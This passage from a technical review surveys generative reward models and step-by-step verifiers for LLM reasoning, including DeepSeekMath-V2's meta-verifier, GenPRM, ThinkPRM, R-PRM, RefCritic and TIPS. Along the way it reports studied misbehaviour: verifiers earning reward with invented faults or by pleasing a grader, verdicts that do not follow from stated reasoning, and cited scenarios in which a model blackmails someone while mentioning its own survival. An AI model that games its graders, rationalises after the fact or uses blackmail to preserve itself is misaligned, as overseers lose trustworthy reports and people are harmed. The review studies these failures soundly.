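For each training pair, Sun and colleagues sample eight judgements and train the evaluator to prefer the best to the worst. When all eight reach the right verdict, they differ only in the quality of their critiques. About 3,000 of the 8,000 preference pairs are of this kind. DeCert also made verdicts less dependent on which answer came first. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by up to 14.8 points over the untrained model.

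DeCert's 52.0% on JudgeBench cannot be compared directly with the 82.0% in Wang and colleagues' study because the scoring differs. DeCert's test counts a pair only if the evaluator is right in both orders. GRAM-R², an evaluator that appears in both papers, scores 81.0% in one and 43.7% in the other, although the papers may have used different versions of it.

**EnGRICH** scores critiques against its generated points. It also uses the points when every attempt at a pair gets the verdict wrong, because the attempts then all earn the same reward and the evaluator learns nothing from them. In these cases, EnGRICH shows the evaluator which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the correct verdict, and lets it try again.

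Li and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped two other language models revise answers to maths, coding and general questions. EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than critiques from the methods it was compared with. This test is valuable because a critique that names an imaginary fault gives the reviser nothing to fix, even if it closely resembles a human critique.

Another method needs no outside standard. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a critique for its similarity to other critiques by the same model. Performance fell when the researchers gave extra reward to the least similar critiques instead, which suggests that agreement carries some information. But if most of a model's critiques share a mistake, this reward reinforces it.

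### Invented faults in mathematical proofs

The same problem arises with mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and then score it. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematical experts scored the first training proofs on the same scale. The initial reward, for output in the right format, was

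R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. If the expert gives a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, multiplies the reward:

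R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis with the right score but invented faults now receives little or no reward. After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier both provided the training reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. It also mainly checks the faults that the verifier lists, so an analysis that finds only one of a proof's two fatal gaps and gives the proof a score of 0 could still earn full marks.

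Checking a listed fault is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues use automated checks to replace human labels. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This process completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training.

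The verifier then served as the generative reward model for training a proof writer. Expert graders gave the final model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. The model used a large amount of computation to write, check and revise its proofs. This result is good evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

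### Are human reasons the right standard?

A sound critique can differ from the reference, but most of these methods treat disagreement with it as a fault. In one comparison from Wang and colleagues' study, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The weaker answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. GPT-5 objects that the answer overlooks Douglas Hurd, another minister. This is a reasonable criticism, and one of the human annotators had also noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas. But the annotator's remark was dropped as extraneous when the explanations were split into points.

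GPT-5 still scored 100% on this comparison because its other reasons matched all three remaining human points. The training reward is lower, at (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81, because the unmatched reason comes second in GPT-5's list of four. An evaluator trained on this reward would learn to leave such a point out or move it down the list.

How common the problem appears also depends on the standard used to judge the critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques. Lai and colleagues report 12.4% for the same model and dataset. The first study compared the critiques with human ones, while Lai and colleagues used references that Gemini 3 Pro had compiled from human judgements. Neither number is a direct count of false statements. In the first study, for example, a critique also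 counts as flawed if it raises true but minor objections and misses the main problem.

Sun and colleagues also make the opposite objection, that a critique can resemble a reference and still rely on unsupported claims. DeCert checks claims directly, which avoids both problems in principle. But a model chooses the list of important differences between the answers, and that list works much like a reference. If the list leaves out the decisive error, a critique can get full marks for coverage without mentioning it.

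Most of this evidence concerns preferences, which is the larger limitation for a verifier of reasoning. People can reasonably disagree about whether hashtags spoil an advertisement, but there is a definite answer to whether a step in a proof is valid. The DeepSeekMath-V2 method is better grounded because it deals with proofs. The other methods mainly test whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers, and even by that measure the larger model in Wang and colleagues' study did not improve on maths.

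### Does the critique cause the verdict?

A critique can be true, complete and consistent with the verdict without having led to it. The model may form a verdict while processing the answers and then generate a critique that supports it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only text, so a reward based on that text can't directly measure whether the stated reasoning reflects what the model computed.

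Training an evaluator to write correct critiques may not make its verdicts follow from them. In a failed experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, and the evaluator began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

The simplest test is to remove the critique. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges' verdicts were when they were told not to explain them. On easy comparisons, most judges became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that reasoning helps with maths and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps, but makes little difference when the better answer is obvious and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

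GenRM fits this pattern, since it loses most of its advantage over the discriminative verifier when it writes no critique. But removing the critique tests only whether writing one is useful, not whether the particular reasons in it produced the verdict.

Changing the critique is a more direct test. Researchers have rarely done this with judges, but they have with other models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. With most of the borrowed reasoning included, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 69% of 396 mismatched pairs. It matched in 98.5% of control pairs, where both decisions had led to the same action. The written reasoning therefore usually outweighed the prompt, but it didn't fully determine the action.

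Other models are less consistent. *RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the output of reasoning models. In some cases, the rest of the reasoning shifted but the answer didn't. In others, some Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models changed their answer without acknowledging any correction. The study also found that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its answer follows from its reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between reasoning and answer.

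Edits like these need careful interpretation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that text inserted by hand had small and unstable effects on decisions. They recommend resampling, which means having the model regenerate the passage many times and selecting versions with the desired property, so that the text is something the model would produce. They applied this method to scenarios in which a model blackmails someone and mentions its own survival. The sentences about survival had little effect on whether the blackmail happened, so the stated reason was apparently not the main cause.

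Researchers can also leave the critique unchanged and alter something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges the same pair of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older, extractive system, with labels that were absent, correct, swapped or meaningless. Changing the labels could shift both the verdicts and the explanations. A judge influenced in this way may write an explanation that discusses accuracy and fluency without revealing that the label mattered.

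Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge work in stages. It first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer change. This makes it harder for the judge to adjust the evidence to suit a verdict, although it could still favour one summary when writing the notes.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) edited the internal activations of 41 judges as they ran. The edits began to change the verdict a little over halfway through the network's layers. The researchers also found internal pathways that carry a bias towards answers in a certain position or of a certain length, and could switch them off. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges were right 46% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations was right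 85% of the time, or 69% after the influence of length and other surface features was removed.

A judge can therefore give a wrong verdict even when it has the relevant information. Mukherjee and Sitaram add that finding information inside a judge doesn't prove that the judge used it. Their experiments concern verdicts, so they don't show what role a written critique would play.

A researcher could easily test whether GenRM's verdict depends on its critique by replacing the critique of Tim's $42 solution with one that approves all five steps and measuring the probability of "Yes". A rise towards 1 would mean that the verdict depends on the critique, while a score still near 0 would mean that it depends mainly on the solution itself. Nobody appears to have published this test for GenRM or Prometheus 2. The closest evidence for CLoud is the DeepSeek-GRM study's finding that CLoud's scores barely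 changed even when its critiques changed a lot.

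## What changes when a verifier judges every step?

GenRM's critique may mark each step, but only the probability of its last word counts as the score. In a generative process reward model, every mark is a verdict in its own right. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two stages: the model writes a critique of a step, then scores that step on the basis of the critique. *ScalePRM* (2025), which trains verifiers of several kinds, sets out their outputs side by side:

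- Outcome: y
- Step marks: (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, y)
- Step marks with critiques: ((τ₁, v₁), (τ₂, v₂), …, (τₙ, vₙ), y)

Here τ is the critique of one step, v is the mark for that step ("correct" or "incorrect"), and y is a "Yes" or "No" on the whole solution. For Tim's cable bill, the third kind of verifier writes five critiques and five marks. If the developer has a label for each step, a critique that places the error in step 2 now counts as a mistake, even if it ends in "No".

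Three models from 2025 follow this plan but get their labels from different sources. GenPRM (a different model from GenRM) uses automatic labels, ThinkPRM uses a small sample of human labels, and R-PRM uses a large set of human labels and then trains on its own correct and incorrect judgments.

### GenPRM's labels

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the researchers began each one with "Step 1:" so that the model would divide its work into meaningful steps. A second model then generated 32 rollouts per step on easy problems and 128 on the hardest.

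The usual hard label marks a step as correct if any completion succeeds, which lets many wrong steps through. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

P_t = c_t / c_(t−1)

Here c_t is the share of completions from step t that reach the right answer, and c_0 is the share when the model starts from the problem alone. A step counts as correct if P_t is at least 0.8.

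Suppose the model solves Tim's problem in 90% of its attempts from step 2, but in only 10% from step 3, which prices the bundle at $8. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.11, so step 3 gets the label "incorrect". With 32 completions, the hard label would be "correct" about 97% of the time. The ratio also judges steps in hard problems more fairly, since a step that lowers the success rate from 10% to 9% scores 0.9 and passes.

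This label measures progress as well as correctness. Zhao and colleagues assume that a good step should make the answer easier to reach, so a true statement that sends the solver in the wrong direction could fail. F1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier finds the first wrong step or passes a correct solution, rose modestly, from 73.2 with hard labels to 75.2 with this one. A stricter threshold of 1.0 lowered it to 72.3.

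### Critiques checked by running code

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the training critiques. For each step, it wrote an analysis and then a short Python program to check the step. The researchers ran the program and gave the output back to the model, which continued from there. If the output contradicted the analysis, the model usually went over the step again until the two agreed.

An example from the paper's trained verifier shows why this can help. A solution replaces cos 86° with sin 2°. In its analysis, the verifier accepts the step, citing the rule that cos(90° − x) equals sin x. The code's output then shows that the two values are not equal. The verifier calculates them in its reasoning as about 0.070 and 0.035. After several false starts, it works out that 90 − 86 is 4, so the step should have used sin 4°, and marks the step as wrong.

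At the end of each solution, QwQ-32B also named the first wrong step, if any. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's judgements matched the progress labels on every step. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 items. The filter is much stricter than GenRM's, because a critique of a five-step solution has to match five labels. But it checks only the judgements, so an unsound reason for a correct judgement can still pass.

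The researchers trained verifiers of three sizes on this data. For vote averaging, they sampled eight critiques of each step, averaged the probability of "Yes", and marked the step as wrong if the average fell below 0.5.

| Verifier | One critique per step | Eight critiques per step |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 7B, same data without critiques | 60.0 | – |
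| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, discriminative | 78.3 | – |

With its votes averaged, the 7B model overtook a discriminative model ten times its size, trained on about fifteen times as many examples. Averaging helped most on the hardest problems, adding 2.3 points on GSM8K and 7.0 on Omni-MATH. Because the votes are averaged at each step, the result still shows where the error is, which an average of GenRM's scores would not.

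The row without critiques is the most informative comparison, because that model also judges every step and was trained on the same labels. Writing critiques added 15 points. Most of the gain came from finding errors. On Omni-MATH, the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier identified the right step rose from 45.5% to 63.5%, while the share of correct solutions it passed rose from 72.6% to 77.4%. The code mattered less, since with eight votes a version trained on written analysis alone scored 78.8 and the full method scored 80.5.

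The critiques also helped correct answers. When Gemma 3 12B revised its answers to AMC23 competition problems using GenPRM's feedback, its accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.0% after one round and 76.9% after three. The paper doesn't compare this with sampling more answers, a test that the judges in JETTS failed.

### ThinkPRM: a thousand critiques

A reasoning model already checks its own work at length, so it may need little training to check someone else's. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025). They had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. For training, they kept 1,000 critiques, covering about 8,000 steps, whose marks matched the human labels on every step. The discriminative model they used for comparison was trained on all 712,000 labels in the training set.

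The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, writes one long chain of thought that goes through all the steps in turn. Its 14B version scored 87.3 on ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems and 85.7 on Omni-MATH, up to eight points more than the discriminative model. These scores can't be compared with GenPRM's because they leave out the two easier parts of the benchmark and appear to measure whether the verifier correctly accepts or rejects the whole solution, without requiring it to locate the error.

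Part of the gain over an untrained judge comes from producing usable verdicts more often. Before training, the 1.5B model gave no usable verdict on more than half of the solutions, because it repeated itself, reached its output limit or started solving the problem itself. After training, this happened on about 2% of solutions, and the model's score on OlympiadBench rose from 5.0 to 76.3. The 14B model had fewer of these failures before training, and its score rose from 72.8 to 87.3.

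Khalifa and colleagues' most direct evidence on outcome supervision comes from comparing two ways of filtering training critiques. They trained one 1.5B verifier on critiques whose marks matched the human labels at every step, and another on critiques whose last mark matched the correctness of the final answer, much like GenRM's filter. The step filter kept only 65,000 critiques and the outcome filter kept 128,000, yet the verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a beam search on MATH problems. Since the type of model and critique was the same, the difference probably comes from the bad reasoning that the outcome filter lets through.

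In a 14-domain comparison by Lee and colleagues, a generative step verifier did worse than an outcome verifier. They tested selection among finished solutions, whereas beam search requires judging unfinished ones, so their finding may not conflict with the beam search result.

Judging all the steps in one chain has a drawback that Khalifa and colleagues call "step label interference". Once ThinkPRM marks a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect. This does no harm if the first mark is right, but if it is a false alarm, the marks that follow don't provide independent evidence.

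### R-PRM: learning from its own judgements

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with an ordinary 7B maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and used far more data. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four analyses of each PRM800K case, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with the human label, about 289,000. Each analysis follows a fixed list: what the earlier steps did, where the new step's figures come from, whether the step is consistent with what came before, and whether its calculation is right.

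They then improved the verifier without any new labels, using the DPO loss that Mahan and colleagues applied to whole answers. This took 269,000 pairs of analyses, one with the right judgement of a step and one with the wrong one. With ten analyses per step, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 65.2 to 70.4. A discriminative 7B model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5. (She and colleagues print 58.5 for it, but the four scores in their table average 56.5.)

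The preference training also made the verifier stricter. On Omni-MATH, it correctly located the error in 55.5% of the faulty solutions, up from 40.1%, but it accepted only 65.6% of the correct ones, down from 75.5%.

An example from the paper shows an error that a verifier can catch only by considering earlier steps. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime whose reversed digits do not form a prime. The solution establishes that 19 is prime but moves on to 23 without checking 91. Since 32 isn't prime, it answers 23. The right answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. Everything the solution says about 23 is true except that it is the smallest. Two discriminative models scored the step about 23 at 0.99 and 0.86, while R-PRM identified the omission and scored it at 0.05.

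### Prompting a reasoning model instead

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tests step-by-step evaluation without training the evaluator. For each step k, the prompt contains the problem, steps 1 to k − 1 and step k, with instructions to judge only step k, without solving the problem, and answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The model must also ignore whether the step is useful, so the standard differs from GenPRM's relative progress. Each step is judged in a separate call, and the earliest step marked 0 is the predicted first error.

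The researchers compared this with a single pass, in which the model reads the whole solution and identifies the first wrong step. They also tried both methods with a majority vote. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Model | One pass | One pass, with votes | Step by step | Step by step, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 45.0 | – | 60.0 | – |
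| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

When judging step by step, QwQ-32B scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3, and combining several of its judgments by vote gave it a clear lead. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a discriminative model, needs far less computation per solution.

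GenPRM's base models are the same DeepSeek distillations, so comparing the two papers suggests what its training added. At 7B, training raised the score from 64.8 to 75.2, or from 73.7 to 80.5 with votes. At 32B it added nothing. The prompted model scored 78.6, or 82.8 with votes, and GenPRM scored 77.6 and 82.6. The prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled test, but specialised training seems to matter most for small models.

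### More reasoning or finer judgements?

Step-by-step prompting makes the model judge each step separately, but it also makes the model write much more, since a typical ProcessBench solution has between seven and eight steps. Voting over eight one-pass critiques per solution helps to separate these two effects because it uses about the same amount of compute.

For QwQ-32B, eight votes on the whole solution added 2.3 points, and judging each step separately added 4.8. About half of the improvement therefore came from using more compute, and the other half from judging one step at a time. Separate judgements beat votes by 3.9 points for the 7B model, 3.8 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 0.8 for the 32B DeepSeek model, though the last gap is small enough to be chance.

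Asking a model to mark every step doesn't achieve this by itself. Khalifa and colleagues prompted models not trained as verifiers to mark every step in one pass, instead of giving a single yes or no at the end. On OlympiadBench, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hardly changed, from 72.8 to 73.3, and QwQ-32B-Preview fell from 50.6 to 40.1. Reasoning about each step separately seems to help.

The choice of model matters more than either. When judging in one pass, the 32B DeepSeek model scored 30 points more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size but doesn't write long chains of thought. The gap narrowed to 19 points when they judged step by step. So splitting the task partly makes up for shallow reasoning and helps less when the model already reasons at length. The models were also trained differently, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The GenPRM comparison with and without critiques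 is clearer evidence that reasoning before a judgement helps.

These comparisons don't show that judging steps is better for every purpose. In Best-of-8 selection with the 32B DeepSeek model, judging each step separately did no better than judging the whole answer, and judging all the steps in one pass did worse than either, at 48.1%.

### Fewer false approvals, more false rejections

A solution passes a step verifier only if every step passes, so approval is harder to get. In the prompting study, which checked verdicts against final answers, step judging had higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the solutions it approved had the right answer. Its false positive rates were only 3.8% and 3.5%. However, it had lower recall, meaning that it approved fewer of the solutions whose answers were right.

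Some of those rejections were deserved. In the 90 rejected solutions with right answers that the researchers read, the flagged steps fell into five groups:

| What the flagged step contained | Share |
|---|---|
| An error that the solution never corrected | 35.6% |
| An error that a later step corrected | 8.9% |
| Sound reasoning | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 18.9% |
| Text garbled by the way the solution was split | 13.3% |

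In one solution from the first group, two circles meet at the origin and one other point. The solution wrongly discards the origin as not being an intersection, but still gets the right slope for the line through both points. The last three groups, more than half of the total, are plain mistakes by the verifier or the software around it.

Whether it is worse to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one depends on the problem. When few of the sampled answers are right, rejecting one may leave no right answer to choose, and whole-answer judging selected better on such problems. Step judging did better on problems where many of the samples were right, since a strict verifier can reject some of those and still leave others. Averaging the two scores kept most of the precision of step judging and most of the recall of whole-answer judging.

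### What it costs

Choosing among eight answers of ten steps each takes eight critiques if the verifier judges whole answers, 80 if it judges each step, and 640 if it votes eight times on each step. The amount of computation also depends on the length of the critiques. Without voting, GenPRM wrote about 2,800 tokens per solution on MATH and 4,900 on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. The prompting study estimates computation as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, a 7B evaluator that writes 3,000 tokens about a 1,000-token answer from a 70B model adds 30% to the computation used for the answer. Ten critiques of that length, one per step, would take three times as much computation as the answer.

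One saving is to judge whole answers first and check the steps only of those that score above 0.99.

Splitting a solution into steps is also difficult. Software usually cuts at blank lines, which works badly for code and can run two equations together. The prompting study had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert the breaks instead. This also helped existing discriminative models, raising the 72B one from 48.2% to 49.9% in Best-of-8 selection, but it requires an extra pass by a large model.

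To rank answers, the developer also has to combine each answer's step scores into one. The study's preferred method, mean_logit, converts each score to log-odds, averages them and converts the average back to a probability. (The formula in the paper leaves out the logarithm that the name implies.) If the five steps of Tim's solution scored 0.99, 0.99, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90, the lowest score would be 0.10, while mean_logit would give 0.91, which almost hides the wrong step. For the reasoning models, mean_logit worked better than taking the lowest score, perhaps because those models mark so many correct steps as wrong, but it lowered the 72B discriminative model's result from 48.2% to 43.8%.

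All three trained verifiers learned only from maths. ThinkPRM nevertheless beat the discriminative verifier it was compared with by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming, although the physics set had only 86 questions. Training it on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 improved its results in maths but made them somewhat worse elsewhere. The prompted 32B model, which combined step and whole-answer scores, had the highest average across economics, engineering and law, at 58.3% compared with 55.1% for the best discriminative model. But in law it did worse than two discriminative outcome models when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the answers.

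Newer work extends step judging to problems with images. A later version of *VRPRM* (2025) describes two such models from 2026. Athena-PRM keeps a step label only when a weak and a strong model give the same label, and EVPV-PRM checks what a solution assumes about the image. *VRPRM* also notes that good reasoning traces for training remain expensive to collect.

Solutions that correct themselves are the hardest case. One solution in the group of 90 divides pencils among three bags. An early step gives the largest possible remainder as 1, and a later step corrects it to 2. A verifier that sees only the steps so far has to mark the early step as wrong, so a rule that rejects any solution with a wrong step rejects this one. Reasoning models constantly correct themselves like this, trying and abandoning ideas over thousands of words.

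The prompting study avoids the problem by applying step judgements only to the short summary that a reasoning model writes after its chain of thought. For the whole-answer score, it tested both the summary and the full chain, and neither was clearly better. Using the full chain gave two more right answers out of 30 on AIME24 but slightly worse results on AMC23. The drawback of judging steps only in the summary is that the summary can leave out a gap in the reasoning that produced it.

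Another remedy is to show the verifier the later steps, as in the GPRM study. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) criticises the usual training objective for classifying each step without modelling how it depends on the previous one. One earlier method, CRM, models the point at which a solution first becomes invalid. The 2026 paper argues that verifiers should learn from step and outcome labels together and allow flexible transitions between reasoning states, possibly including a return from a wrong state to a right one.

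## Can outcome labels alone teach a model to locate errors?

GenPRM, ThinkPRM and R-PRM were trained on step labels to judge steps, but their success doesn't prove that the labels were necessary. A more direct test is to reward a critic only for results that an answer checker can measure, then see whether it can find the faulty step.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to a repair

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, began with a method much like GenRM's. They had a 32B reasoning model write critiques of maths solutions and kept about 10,000 that reached the right verdict. They then trained two 14B models to imitate those critiques, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

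Imitation improved the verdicts but hardly improved the advice. On AIME25 competition problems, the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet when the original Qwen model revised its answers using these critiques, its accuracy was 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without revision. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning. (Even the 80.6% may be less impressive than it looks. If the test answers were wrong as often as this model's answers usually are, rejecting all of them would have scored about 86%.)

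The researchers then continued training with reinforcement learning, using the reward

R = R_j + λ × R_r

R_j is 1 if the critic's verdict on the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_r applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The solving model then writes eight revisions using the critic's suggestions, and R_r is the share that reach the right answer.

Suppose two critiques reject Tim's $42 solution. One identifies the service missing from the bundle price, and six of its eight revisions reach $34. The other attributes the error to the price of Netflix, and only two of its eight revisions reach $34. The critiques receive rewards of 1.75 and 1.25 when λ is 1, but both receive 1 when λ is 0.

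The repair reward needs only the final answer, but it is an imperfect test of whether a critique found the error, because a suggestion that gave away the answer would also produce successful revisions. The researchers removed critiques that might do this from the imitation data, but the reward formula does not penalize it.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the Qwen version of RefCritic scored 68.0, up from 49.7 for the same model with only a prompt. The R1 version scored 77.1, up from 68.8. RefCritic doesn't output step numbers, so a separate Qwen model read each critique and extracted the step identified as wrong. During reinforcement learning, the critiques grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen version and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 version.

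An ablation on the Qwen version separates the two rewards. The table shows the solving model's accuracy after one round of critique and revision.

| Critic's training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or both rewards instead | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

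The verdict reward alone produced about three quarters, or slightly more, of the total gain over imitation. Some of that gain probably comes from better verdicts, because the solver revises an answer only when the critic rejects it. For the R1 version, adding the repair reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME25 and slightly lowered it on the other two sets. The ablation measures repair, so it does not show how much either reward contributed to locating errors.

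### Rewarding only the verdict

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests this more cleanly. In its method, TIPS, a model reasons at length about a solution, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step marks.

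Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. The Thinking version of the same model, which reasons at greater length, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It then outscored Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which learned from step labels and scored 78.3.

Some of the Thinking model's improvement may have little to do with finding errors. Before training, it scored 52.1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but 70.1 on the harder MATH problems. This suggests that it was too strict or often failed to give a usable answer, and training may have fixed that.

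The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 3,200 labels with two methods that produce step scores without written reasoning. The resulting models scored 28.6 and 26.7, and even with 197,000 solutions they reached only 45.3 and 41.5. The labels and the base model were the same, so the large difference must come from the method. Written reasoning lets the model check the steps before it predicts the outcome, and reinforcement learning then makes the checks that lead to correct predictions more likely.

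Fan and colleagues support this explanation with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning Z adds about the true step labels Y beyond what is in the model's internal representation R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the true outcome D before the model writes anything, H_b(P_e) is the binary entropy of the model's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about D that would remain if every step label were known.

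Suppose half the solutions have wrong answers, the model can't tell which before it writes, and 10% of its final predictions are wrong. The first two terms are then 1 and 0.47 bits. If solutions with right answers contain wrong steps as rarely as in ProcessBench's GSM8K set, the last term is about 0.11 bits, so the reasoning must add at least 0.42 bits. If wrong steps are as common in them as in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH set, the last term is about 0.70 bits. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning adds any information.

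A model could satisfy even a positive bound without being able to locate an error, because detecting that some step is wrong already provides information about the step labels. The ProcessBench results are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

The theory suggests that the method should work less well when shortcuts reveal the outcome, training fails to improve the verdicts, the base model is weak, or individual steps are only loosely connected to success. The last condition can apply to AI agents, which can take a bad step and still complete their task. On AgentProcessBench, TIPS raised the accuracy of finding the first bad step by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, and no model reached 50%.

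### The weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, try to recover step labels without written reasoning. Their discriminative model, LCA, estimates the probability that each prefix of a solution (everything up to a given step) contains an error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the correct labels for Tim's five prefixes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The model is trained only on the label for the whole solution, which is the largest of these, 1.

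When the researchers used the highest prefix probability as the score for the whole solution, the model became an outcome model. It gave early prefixes a probability near 0 and detected errors only at the last step, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the label.

LCA instead uses a weighted average of the prefix probabilities p_t:

score = Σ w_t × p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α)

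Higher probabilities get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The temperature α controls how evenly the weight is spread. The table applies both methods to Tim's solution, with α = 1.

| Probabilities for the five prefixes | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

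Because the solution is wrong, training favours a high error score. The weighted average penalises the second row, where the model waits until the end to flag the error. It also favours the third row, where the model calls everything wrong, but correct solutions counteract this. For example, "Tim pays $60 for cable" can also begin a correct solution that reaches $34, and a high error probability there increases the loss. The researchers prove that the true prefix labels give the lowest expected loss if correct prefixes appear often enough in correct solutions and α is small enough.

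Trained on final-answer labels, LCA averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench with a 7B Qwen model and 37.6 with a 3B Llama model. These were the best averages among the methods the researchers trained for comparison, but TIPS scored far higher. LCA also depended slightly on step labels, because the researchers used the MATH section of ProcessBench to choose α.

LCA did much better when human annotations determined whether each training solution contained any error. A Qwen3-4B version trained without the error locations scored 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on the step labels. An accurate label for the whole solution can therefore be almost as useful as step labels. However, the labels can't account for all of the improvement from 40.2, because the base model and the training solutions also changed.

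To simulate solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones and kept the label "correct". The score fell only to 62.0. Real cases may lower the score more, since the same kind of harmless slip could repeatedly receive the wrong label.

### Connecting each step to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduce Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), in which the step scores combine into a prediction of the outcome. For each step, the model estimates h_t, the probability that the solution first goes wrong there, given that the earlier steps were sound. The probability that a solution of T steps stays sound to the end is

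S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

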